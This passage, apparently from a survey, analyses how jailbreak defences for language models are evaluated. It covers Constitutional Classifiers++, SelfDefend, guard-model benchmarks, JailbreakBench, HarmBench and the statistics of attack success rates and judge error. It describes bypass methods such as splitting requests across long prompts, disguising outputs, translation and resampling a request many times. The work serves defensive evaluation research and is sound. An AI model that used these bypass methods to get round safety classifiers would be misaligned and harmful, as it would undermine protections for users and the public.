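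*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor, also from Anthropic. Further testing had found two weaknesses in the original. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a long prompt to get past the input classifier, or disguise the response to get past the output classifier. These methods also made the target model less capable, though the loss varied a lot between attacks. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

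The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It was more expensive, so the team next put a cheaper classifier in front of it and sent on only the exchanges that the cheaper one flagged. In the final system, this first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the target model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). With $a_t$ for the activations at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ for weights learned in training:

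$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} a_t + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The target model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combined the two scores. But like GradSafe, the probe needs access to the target model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't add one themselves.

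The table gives Anthropic's results. A "serious jailbreak" here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Test queries | Jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
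| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is much less certain because it is estimated from very few jailbreaks. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. That calculation treats the queries as independent and ignores changes in the target model and the competition rules. There is too little data to tell whether the final system is more robust than the two-stage one.

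In the competition, no single jailbreak got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues say that expert testers outside the competition did find jailbreaks that worked across the questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the number found depends partly on who is testing.

### SelfDefend

SelfDefend reduces delay in another way, by checking the prompt while the target model works on its answer. The name comes from the idea that a model can often recognise a harmful request that it would nevertheless answer, so a second copy of the same model can act as its guard. The process has four steps:

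1. The system sends the user's prompt to the target model and to a second model, the detector.
2. The target model starts its answer, and the system holds that answer back.
3. The detector follows a fixed instruction. One version asks it to quote any part of the prompt that breaks safety policy. The other asks it to summarise the user's real intention first and then judge the summary. If it finds nothing wrong, it outputs "No".
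4. If the detector outputs "No", the system releases the answer. Otherwise it sends a refusal that names the harmful part.

For most ordinary prompts, the detector finishes before the user would notice a delay. Wang and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as detectors. To make a cheaper detector, they had GPT-4 label 38,961 English prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-7B on its answers for each version of the instruction.

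The researchers who designed SelfDefend ran this comparison themselves, and report that SelfDefend with these trained detectors was the best defence in 55 of 60 settings, which combined ten attacks with six target models. However, the comparison uses an attack success rate (ASR) for SelfDefend and a bypass rate for Llama Guard. An attack on SelfDefend counts as successful only if it passes the detector and the target model doesn't refuse, while an attack on Llama Guard counts as successful if it passes the guard.

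Llama Guard 3 filtered the Bengali prompts better than the intention-based detector did. With GPT-4 as the target, it let 37.8% of them through, compared with 56.5% for the detector. But the complete SelfDefend system had an ASR of 4.4%, because GPT-4 refused nearly all of these prompts by itself. Without any defence, its ASR was 7.6%.

Wang and colleagues also give results for the detectors alone, which allow a fairer comparison. SelfDefend's intention-based detector still does better than Llama Guard 3, but by a smaller margin than the headline result suggests. Across ten attacks and four target models, the average bypass rate was 18.4% for the intention-based detector, 22.0% for the quoting detector and 26.3% for Llama Guard 3. The intention-based detector let through fewer attacks than Llama Guard 3 in 33 of the 40 settings, tied in two and let through more in five, four of which used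 Bengali prompts. Some attacks reuse the same prompts for every target, so the 40 settings are not all independent tests.

In a smaller test, the team put Llama Guard 3 inside the SelfDefend system and ran three attacks against the whole system. The average ASR over four target models was 19.6% with Llama Guard 3 and 15.7% with the intention-based detector. Much of SelfDefend's apparent lead over Llama Guard 3 therefore seems to come from counting the target model's refusals, which also lower Llama Guard 3's ASR when it protects the same model.

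### Precision, recall and F1

Most papers on guard models don't run attacks on a defended system. They give the guard a set of labelled texts and count its mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

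F1 scores from benchmarks with different shares of harmful text are not directly comparable. A filter that flags 70 of 100 attack prompts and 10 of 200 harmless ones has a precision of 87.5% (70/80), a recall of 70% and an F1 of 77.8%. If the test had 2,000 harmless prompts and the same filter still flagged 5% of them, it would raise 100 false alarms, and precision would fall to 41% and F1 to 52%.

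Only 6.5% of the 945 responses in one of Oblakov and colleagues' test sets were harmful. When they scored the same guard with two different test programs, the second produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss, enough to lower precision from 0.689 to 0.568.

The next table shows some of the F1 scores, in per cent, that Liu and colleagues report. Their own guard, RealGuard, replaces written reasoning with a few internal computation steps.

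| Guard | Requests, average | Responses, average | HarmBench responses | SafeRLHF responses | Milliseconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 84.8 | 44.9 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 65.5 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 43.7 | 62 |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 77.9 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 76.5 | 81.3 | 87.1 | 70.9 | 64 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 83.7 | 79.1 | 86.7 | 63.4 | 64 |
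| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.0 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 792 |
| RealGuard-8B | 82.8 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 72.5 | 57 |

Larger benchmarks count for more in the averages, which can decide the ranking. Qwen3Guard's loose mode averages seven points higher than its strict mode on requests, yet strict mode scores higher on four of the six request benchmarks. Loose mode leads mainly because ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, supplies about 41% of the items.

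These results offer little support for having guard models write out their reasoning before each decision. Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode does about as well as GuardReasoner-8B in a twelfth of the time. Islam and colleagues likewise note that reasoning guards don't consistently beat others. Liu and colleagues retrained GuardReasoner to output labels directly. Average F1 over requests, responses and refusals fell by one point for the 8B model and rose by half a point for the 3B model. But both models had already learned from written explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that training on them is useless.

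Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards through the same tests, and their own came third. It dropped to fifth when they left out the three groups of tests they had written. They also found that at least 21% of one English prompt set and 27% of a Russian one overlapped with their training data, which may have raised their guard's scores.

The two comparisons can give very different scores for the same guard. Llama Guard 3-8B has an F1 of 54% on ToxicChat in one and 30% in the other. Differences in prompt format, dataset version or test program could explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause, so scores from different tables are not directly comparable.

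Both comparisons come from teams that built one of the guards tested. *AprielGuard* and Islam and colleagues also test their own guards, and both report that these outperform existing ones. Such comparisons are probably more reliable for guards that the team did not build. In both the RealGuard and HiveTraceGuard-Pro comparisons, for instance, Qwen3Guard-8B does better than Llama Guard 3 and 4 on most of the shared types of test, and neither team built any of these three guards.

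### Harm policies and benchmark labels

Llama Guard 3-8B is about two points behind Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode on HarmBench responses, but 26 points behind on SafeRLHF. Llama Guard 3 may be a worse classifier, and HarmBench may be too easy to show the difference. Alternatively, the people who labelled SafeRLHF may have used a broader definition of harm than Llama Guard's policy does, in which case some of its "misses" would be correct under that policy.

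Qwen3Guard's two modes help to test the second explanation, because switching between them changes only how the model treats borderline text. Going from strict to loose mode lowers F1 by 0.4 points on HarmBench responses and by 7.4 points on SafeRLHF. SafeRLHF therefore seems to contain many more responses that are harmful under one reasonable policy and acceptable under another.

The effect is even clearer for requests. Loose mode raises Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 on ToxicChat by 14 points and lowers it by 15 on Aegis, another safety benchmark. The two benchmarks use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and neither mode matches both, so a low score on either can reflect a difference in policy.

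This accounts for only part of the SafeRLHF gap. Even in loose mode, Qwen3Guard is almost 19 points ahead of Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, a related dataset by an overlapping team, Llama Guard 3 is also about 19 points behind strict Qwen3Guard. Switching modes there changes Qwen3Guard's score by only about one point, so the texts it labels controversial can't explain that gap. Llama Guard's policy may leave out categories of harm that these datasets include, or the model may miss harmful text that its policy covers.

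The published scores can't distinguish between these possibilities. Someone would have to check a sample of the SafeRLHF responses that Llama Guard 3 let through against the model's written policy. Until then, a difference in harm policies is a plausible partial cause of the gap, and the 44.9% is weak evidence about how well Llama Guard 3 applies its own policy.

### Why F1 does not give the attack success rate

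F1 penalises false alarms, while ASR counts only successful attacks, so a guard with a better F1 can have a worse ASR. When classifying requests, Qwen3Guard-8B has a higher average F1 in loose mode than in strict mode (83.7% against 76.5%), but loose mode misses 22% of harmful requests, about four times the 5% that strict mode misses.

Recall, the share of harmful requests a guard model flags, is closer than F1 to what an attacker faces, but the labelled requests used to measure it may be much easier to recognise than jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3, for example, has an F1 of 98.9% on HarmBench requests, but in the SelfDefend tests it let through 41% to 61% of prompts from an attack that breaks up and disguises the request.

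Even on real attack prompts, the bypass rate differs from the ASR because the target model can refuse prompts that the guard lets through, as GPT-4's refusals of the Bengali prompts showed. Benchmarks for output guards supply fixed responses, often from other models, while a deployed guard has to classify whatever its own target model writes under attack. Measuring the ASR therefore requires running the attacks against the guard and the target model together.

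## How a common benchmark is assembled

Two benchmarks from 2024, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, set the pattern for running attacks under fixed conditions. Before then, research teams mostly designed their own tests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation setups in ten earlier papers and concluded that results from different papers were essentially incomparable. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) criticised the same problem but focused on defences that wrap around a running model, so their benchmark is closer to a comparison of plugin-based defences.

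### Base requests

JailbreakBench has 100 base requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as malware, fraud and privacy. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took the others from older collections. Each request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, so a filter that reacts only to the topic would block both. For example, one harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart is about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

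HarmBench is larger and more varied, with 510 requests: 200 are plain, 100 come with background text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them to ask for things that violate laws or norms, using a summary of four AI companies' usage policies as a guide. They removed or changed any requests that many people might make for good reasons.

HarmBench was also meant to include some requests that a search engine could not answer. In a small check, one author searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three collections. The search found answers to half of the AdvBench requests but to none of the HarmBench requests with background text. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on the requests with background text, and less often on the copyright ones. Two papers' "HarmBench" results can therefore differ because the papers used different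 parts of the benchmark.

### Settings, baseline defences and judges

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Both benchmarks remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token. They also limit response length, to 150 tokens in JailbreakBench and 512 in HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when the judge looked for set phrases. Even with fixed settings, Chao and colleagues got ASRs that differed by one to three percentage points when they ran the same models through a cloud service and on their own computers.

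JailbreakBench includes five baseline defences: SmoothLLM, a perplexity filter, erase-and-check, a defence that swaps each word for a synonym with 5% probability, and one that deletes words that aren't in an English dictionary. HarmBench can also test external defences, but its experiments focus on safety measures built into the target model.

Both teams chose a judge by checking candidates against human labels. For JailbreakBench, three experts labelled 300 pairs of prompts and responses, 200 from attacks and 100 from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, matched their majority label on 90.7% of pairs, GPT-4 matched it on 90.3%, and a list of refusal phrases matched it on only 56%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time.

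Mazeika and colleagues trained a judge by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on labels from GPT-4. They also tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as a response that begins with a refusal and then complies. On their validation set, their judge agreed with people 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4. But on JailbreakBench's pairs, the same judge agreed with the experts only 78.3% of the time, largely because it marked many harmless responses as harmful. A judge's accuracy on one set of responses is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

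The two judges also apply different standards. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the resulting code has errors, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model refuses, not how capable the model is. JailbreakBench counts a response as a success only if it gives specific details.

### The two benchmarks in 2026

JailbreakBench's original scores are now mostly of historical interest. Its four targets were Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, and developers have released several generations of models since.

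The requests and judges have stayed in use longer. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standard framework, and Liu and colleagues used it in their 2026 comparison of guard models. In June 2026, Hugging Face's download page for the judges, *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, showed the number 13,500 beside the main judge, apparently its recent downloads. The 2025 survey *SoK* used JailbreakBench's requests, but by June 2026 JailbreakBench's code had not changed for about a year, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software.

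### Three ways to supply attack prompts

The simplest method is to collect attack prompts once and send the same ones to every system, as Pratap and colleagues did with their 100 fluent prompts. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat. If one defence has a lower ASR than another when both protect the same target model, it stopped more of those particular prompts.

Another weakness of public prompts is that developers can train on them. JailbreakBench stores every attack prompt with the response and the judge's verdict, and Chao and colleagues offer the collection as training data. This is useful for making models safer, but a guard model released later may do well on these prompts because it was trained on them.

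A second method tailors the prompts to the undefended target model. The experimenters run an attack against the target alone, save the prompts it finds and replay them with each defence in place. The prompts are the same for every defence around that target but differ between targets. JailbreakBench's own comparison uses this method for most attacks. The table shows its ASRs, in per cent, for the two open-weight targets. The last attack for each target combines a hand-written template with an optimised string.

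| Target model | Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Model-written | 69 | 55 | 69 | 0 | 22 |
| Vicuna | Optimised string | 80 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 11 |
| Vicuna | Hand-written role-play | 90 | 73 | 90 | 1 | 17 |
| Vicuna | Template and string | 89 | 68 | 88 | 24 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | Model-written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | Optimised string | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
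| Llama 2 | Hand-written role-play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | Template and string | 90 | 0 | 73 | 25 | 0 |

Replayed prompts can show that a defence is weak, but they can't show that it is strong. Let $s_i(P)$ be 1 if prompt $P$ gets a harmful answer to base request $i$ from the defended system, and 0 otherwise. The replayed prompt $P_i$ is only one of the prompts an attacker could send, so over $n$ requests:

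$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(P_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{P}\, s_i(P)$$

The left side is the measured ASR and the right side is the worst case. Chao and colleagues make the same point and call replaying prompts possibly the simplest type of evaluation.

Replacing about one word in 20 with a synonym cut the ASR of the template attack on Vicuna from 89% to 2%, while SmoothLLM only cut it to 68%. The real difference between the two defences is probably smaller. The stored prompts may depend on their exact wording, and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for prompts that survive small changes. The substitutions may also garble the request, so that the answer no longer fits it.

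The name of a defence can also obscure which component stops the attacks. Erase-and-check was designed for short hostile strings, yet it stopped almost all the role-play prompts on Vicuna. JailbreakBench's version uses Llama Guard as its safety filter, which probably flagged the complete prompts as harmful without any erasing.

The third method generates new prompts against each defended system, which makes it an adaptive attack. HarmBench allows for this because it runs an attack method on whatever system is under test. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test R2D2, a model-based defence that trains a model on constantly updated attacks. New optimised strings succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. The search targeted the R2D2 model directly, so its low ASR can't come from replaying prompts made for another model. R2D2 helped less against attacks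 unlike the one used in its training.

If two defences face new attacks with the same resources, a lower ASR is evidence that its defence is harder for that attack method to break. That ASR is only a lower limit on what attackers could achieve, because a better method or a longer search might succeed more often. Generating new attacks is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to optimise one string for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 requests take about 33 hours for each defence, whereas replaying stored prompts takes one query per request.

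### Headroom

A defence that only blocks exchanges can't lower the attack success rate (ASR) by more than the target model's ASR without the defence. This limit is called the headroom. Without a defence, Llama 2 had an ASR of 3% or less on three of JailbreakBench's four attacks, so every defence appears to work very well on those attacks and the results can't show that one is better than another.

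Headroom varies just as widely among newer models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 language models on safety, security and privacy. In one test, a second model rewrites jailbreak prompts for each target, and the score is the percentage of attacks the target resists. Gemini 3 scored 20, GPT-5 scored 75 and Claude 4.5 scored 96. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 99.5 across this and two other jailbreak tests, so it must have scored at least 98 on this one.

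Suppose guard A blocks 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and guard B blocks 80%. The table shows what the ASR on these targets would be, in per cent, with each guard.

| Target model | No added guard | Guard A | Guard B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 80 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2 or less | 0.8 or less | 0.4 or less | 0.4 or less |

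Guard B has the same advantage in every row. With 100 requests, however, a test would probably detect that advantage on Gemini 3, could easily miss it on GPT-5, and would almost certainly miss it on either of the last two models. On Qwen3.5-27B, even a perfect guard could lower the ASR by at most two points.

In these results, "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and "Claude 4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, all smaller models than their developers' flagships. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' own content filters on, so the ASRs for these three models may already include the effect of an external defence.

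How much a guard can improve a model's score depends on the attack as well as the model. Gemini 3 scored only 20 on the rewritten prompts but about 95 and 96 on the other two jailbreak tests, one of which uses requests hidden in ciphers and other encodings. Averaging the three scores would obscure the fact that a guard had much room to improve only the first.

An easily jailbroken target model leaves more room for defences to lower the attack success rate, but a guard may help much less on a model that people actually use, so it helps to test on both. When the target already resists most attacks, bypass rates can still reveal differences between input filters.

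### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference in attack success rate (ASR) can be credited to the defences only if the rest of the test is the same.

1. Every defence should face the same base requests. In JailbreakBench, the model-written attack on Vicuna succeeded on 58% of the requests that Chao and colleagues wrote and about 82% of those from older collections. They attribute such gaps mainly to the mix of harm categories.

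2. The target model should be the same version, and for closed models the tests should take place at about the same time. The model-written attack had an ASR of 71% on GPT-3.5 without a defence and 17% with the perplexity filter. Yet the filter made no difference to that attack on Vicuna, which is what one would expect with fluent prompts. The model itself may have changed between the two tests. Chao and colleagues report that optimised strings became much less effective on GPT models after they released the prompts, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

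3. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and the decoding settings should match. JailbreakBench's system prompt for Llama 2 tells it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's only asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers. Some of Llama 2's resistance may come from those instructions. If one defence ran with the stricter prompt and another without it, the comparison would credit the first defence with the prompt's effect.

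4. The attacker should have the same budget and knowledge against every defence. More attempts usually mean more successes, and an attacker who can see a guard's score has more to work with than one who sees only a refusal. Published query counts can be misleading here. The template attack needed only two queries per request on Vicuna, compared with 34 for the model-written attack, but that count leaves out the queries used to prepare the template and its starting string.

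5. Developers should set thresholds on data that is not in the test. Otherwise they can choose whichever threshold happens to suit the test prompts, and the result will look better than the defence's performance on new ones. HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning on the test requests or on others with the same meaning.

6. One judge should score all the defences, and it should not be part of any of them. If an output classifier and the judge were the same model with the same instructions and threshold, the classifier would block every response that the judge would count as harmful. The ASR would be zero however many mistakes the model made. JailbreakBench therefore bars submitted attacks and defences from using its judge.

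7. The experimenters should also run every attack with no defence, under the same settings. This shows the headroom, and for closed models it reveals whether the target has changed since someone collected the prompts. A new no-defence run on GPT-3.5 would have shown how much of the fall from 71% to 17% had nothing to do with the perplexity filter.

8. Harmless prompts should go through the same system at the same thresholds. They need a no-defence run too, because Llama 2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests by itself, while Vicuna refused 9%. Chao and colleagues call this test a simple sanity check. They flag a defence only if it leads to refusals on more than 90% of the harmless requests, so one that blocked half of them could still join the benchmark without a warning.

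9. The experimenters should store the result for each request, as well as the averages. Suppose two defences allow 10 and 20 successful attacks on the same 100 requests. If the first defence's 10 failures are all among the second's 20, there are 10 requests on which only the second failed and none on which only the first did. A standard paired test gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the two sets of failures don't overlap at all, the p-value is about 0.10, which is weak evidence. The two ASRs are the same in both cases. Stored responses also let other researchers score the same test again with a better judge.

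## What an attack success rate measures

A defence with a lower attack success rate (ASR) than another may be no better, even if both face the same requests, attacks, target model and judge. An ASR is an estimate, and it can be wrong because the judge makes mistakes or the sample is small. Even an accurate ASR may not measure what the experimenters wanted to know. These limits matter because researchers often report little else. Of the 28 studies that Xu and colleagues surveyed in *SoK*, 20 evaluated jailbreak attacks by ASR alone.

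### The probability behind the percentage

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken ASRs to the results of medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one, doctors use those figures to predict how other patients will do. In the same way, an ASR on 100 requests is an estimate of a probability that also applies to requests outside the test. Chouldechova and colleagues call it the attack success probability, $\alpha$:

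$$\alpha = \Pr_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(R, G) = 1\,]$$

Here $G$ is a base request from a population $\mathcal{D}$, $R$ is the system's response to the attack, and $s$ is the true success criterion, such as the verdict of an expert who applies a written policy correctly. The attack conditions also affect $\alpha$ because they help determine $R$. They include what the attacker knows, which settings they can change and how many attempts they are allowed. A real test approximates $\mathcal{D}$ with a list of requests and $s$ with an imperfect judge.

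A comparison of two ASRs therefore has to meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack it. The SelfDefend comparison also lacked it, because it used an ASR for one defence and a bypass rate for another. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately estimates its probability.

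Comparisons between types of harm often lack conceptual coherence. If a guard has an ASR of 5% on fraud requests and 20% on malware requests, it may be worse at detecting malware requests, or those requests may be harder. Chouldechova and colleagues note that benchmark designers often make no attempt to match the difficulty of requests across categories.

### Requests that break no rule

Chouldechova and colleagues examined the requests that Chu and colleagues used to test 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The 160 requests covered 16 categories, and each was supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Yet when Chu and colleagues sent each request once with no jailbreak, the attack success rate ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories it was between 80% and 94%.

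Many of the requests behind these figures were harmless, so the figures don't necessarily show that the models were very unsafe. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had also reported that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80% of political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that one clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

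Several of the borderline requests only ask whether the model can do something, such as generate campaign materials. A model that says yes and asks for more details could count as jailbroken. In the example responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the only political request that clearly broke the policy.

This detailed check covered ten requests and relied on the researchers' own reading of the policy, so it doesn't show how many of the 160 were harmless. But mislabelled requests would affect a comparison of defences even if every defence faced the same ones. Suppose 20 of 100 "harmful" requests are harmless and the target model answers all 20. A guard that made no mistakes would have an ASR of 20%, while one that blocked every mention of politics or sex could have a much lower ASR.

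### Repeated attempts

An ASR counts base requests, so it matches the percentage of successful attack prompts only when the attacker sends one prompt per request. For several attempts per request, Luo and Han distinguish average ASR, the share of all attempts that succeed, from ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds.

ASR@N rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt on a request has the same probability $p$ of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is:

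$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. The comparison reported an ASR of 89% for an attack that varies how the target model picks its words, and 31% for optimised strings. But the researchers drew 392 responses per request for the first attack and one for the second, so the gap doesn't show which attack is more effective per attempt.

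Chouldechova and colleagues then tested 49 settings for how the model picks its words, drawing 49 responses per request at each setting. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% at nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success was much higher at settings that made the responses more random.

This can happen because requests differ in how easily they succeed. If 20 of 100 requests succeed every time and the other 80 never do, the ASR is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If every request has a 20% chance on each attempt, the ASR is also 20% after one attempt, but almost 100% after 49. The ASR after many attempts therefore can't be predicted from the ASR after one.

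Even a plain request can become an effective attack if someone sends it often enough. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the earlier study to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one response judged successful for 83% of them. The earlier study's best jailbreak had an ASR of 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the judges were different and some of the requests were harmless, but it suggests that repetition alone could explain much of the jailbreak's success.

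The number of attempts also changes how much better one defence appears than another. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical defences, one of which halves the attacker's chance on each attempt.

| Attempts per request | ASR at 1% per attempt | ASR at 0.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 90 | 60% | 36% |
| 392 | 98% | 86% |

The better defence halves the ASR after one attempt but lowers it by only about an eighth after 392. The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is not true of all defences. A perplexity filter always gives the same result for the same prompt, so repeating a blocked prompt achieves nothing. SmoothLLM changes random characters, so a prompt that fails once can succeed later. A test with one attempt per request could therefore rank SmoothLLM above a defence that would have a lower ASR after 100 attempts.

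### Judge error

A judge can miss harmful responses and count harmless ones as successes. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge counts, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it counts by mistake. These are the judge's own error rates, separate from those of the defence. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

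In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system's responses and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's. Testing only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in error rates.

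The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

False positives matter most when a defence works well, because nearly all the responses are then harmless. Take two hypothetical defences with true attack success rates of 2% and 4%, and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 for both. The expected ASRs are:

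$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.7\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.96 = 8.4\%$$

One defence lets through twice as many successful attacks as the other, but its measured ASR is only a quarter higher. Almost three quarters of the successes that the judge counts against the better defence are mistakes. The judge's errors also make the difference harder to detect. Experimenters would need about 3,800 requests per defence for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, compared with about 1,100 with a perfect judge.

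If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

When the ASR is low, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's FPR. An ASR of 6.7% implies a true rate of 2% if the FPR is 5%, but 0.8% if it is 6%. The judge's error rates also have to be measured on responses like those in the test. If the FPR were 5% with the better defence and 2% with the worse one, the ASRs would be 6.7% and 5.5%, and the worse defence would appear to be better. This could affect SmoothLLM, because judges sometimes count a model's confused reply to a garbled prompt as a success.

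Repeated attempts make false positives even more common. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks. If its errors are independent, after 50 attempts per request it will count 39.5% of requests as successfully attacked, even if every response was harmless.

### Three judges and eight attacks

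Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with the same 50 requests to find out how much the test procedure affects an ASR. They scored the responses with phrase matching, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed written scoring instructions. Phrase matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The table shows the average ASR over the three models, in per cent, for five of the attacks and for all eight.

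| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Model-written rephrasing | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Optimised strings | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| All eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation was the most effective attack according to phrase matching and the classifier, and the least effective according to Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase but gives the attacker nothing useful.

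Qwen3 counted 56 of the 150 fictional-scenario results as successes, while the classifier counted none, so Qwen3 was not simply the stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not have independent labels for the responses, so they can't say how often each judge was right.

In a follow-up test on Vicuna, scored by Qwen3, the researchers changed how many attempts two of the attacks had. Originally, rephrasing had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and the fictional-scenario attack had one response per request. Their success rates were 64% for rephrasing and 32% for the fictional-scenario attack. When the researchers cut rephrasing to a single search of up to five rounds and gave the fictional-scenario attack five responses per request, the rates changed to 16% for rephrasing and 66% for the fictional-scenario attack.

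Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that any of these differences are statistically significant, because they did not repeat the complete experiment to measure variation between runs. Gaps this large on 50 requests are unlikely to come only from the choice of requests. But the follow-up changed both the number of responses and the structure of the search, so it can't show how much each contributed.

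A third experiment used repetition alone. In the main test, plain requests to Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 0% according to all three judges. When the researchers sent each request 100 times at a common default setting, the ASR rose to 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. In an informal manual check, it was about 42%. Some of the increase seems to be real, but phrase matching greatly exaggerated it.

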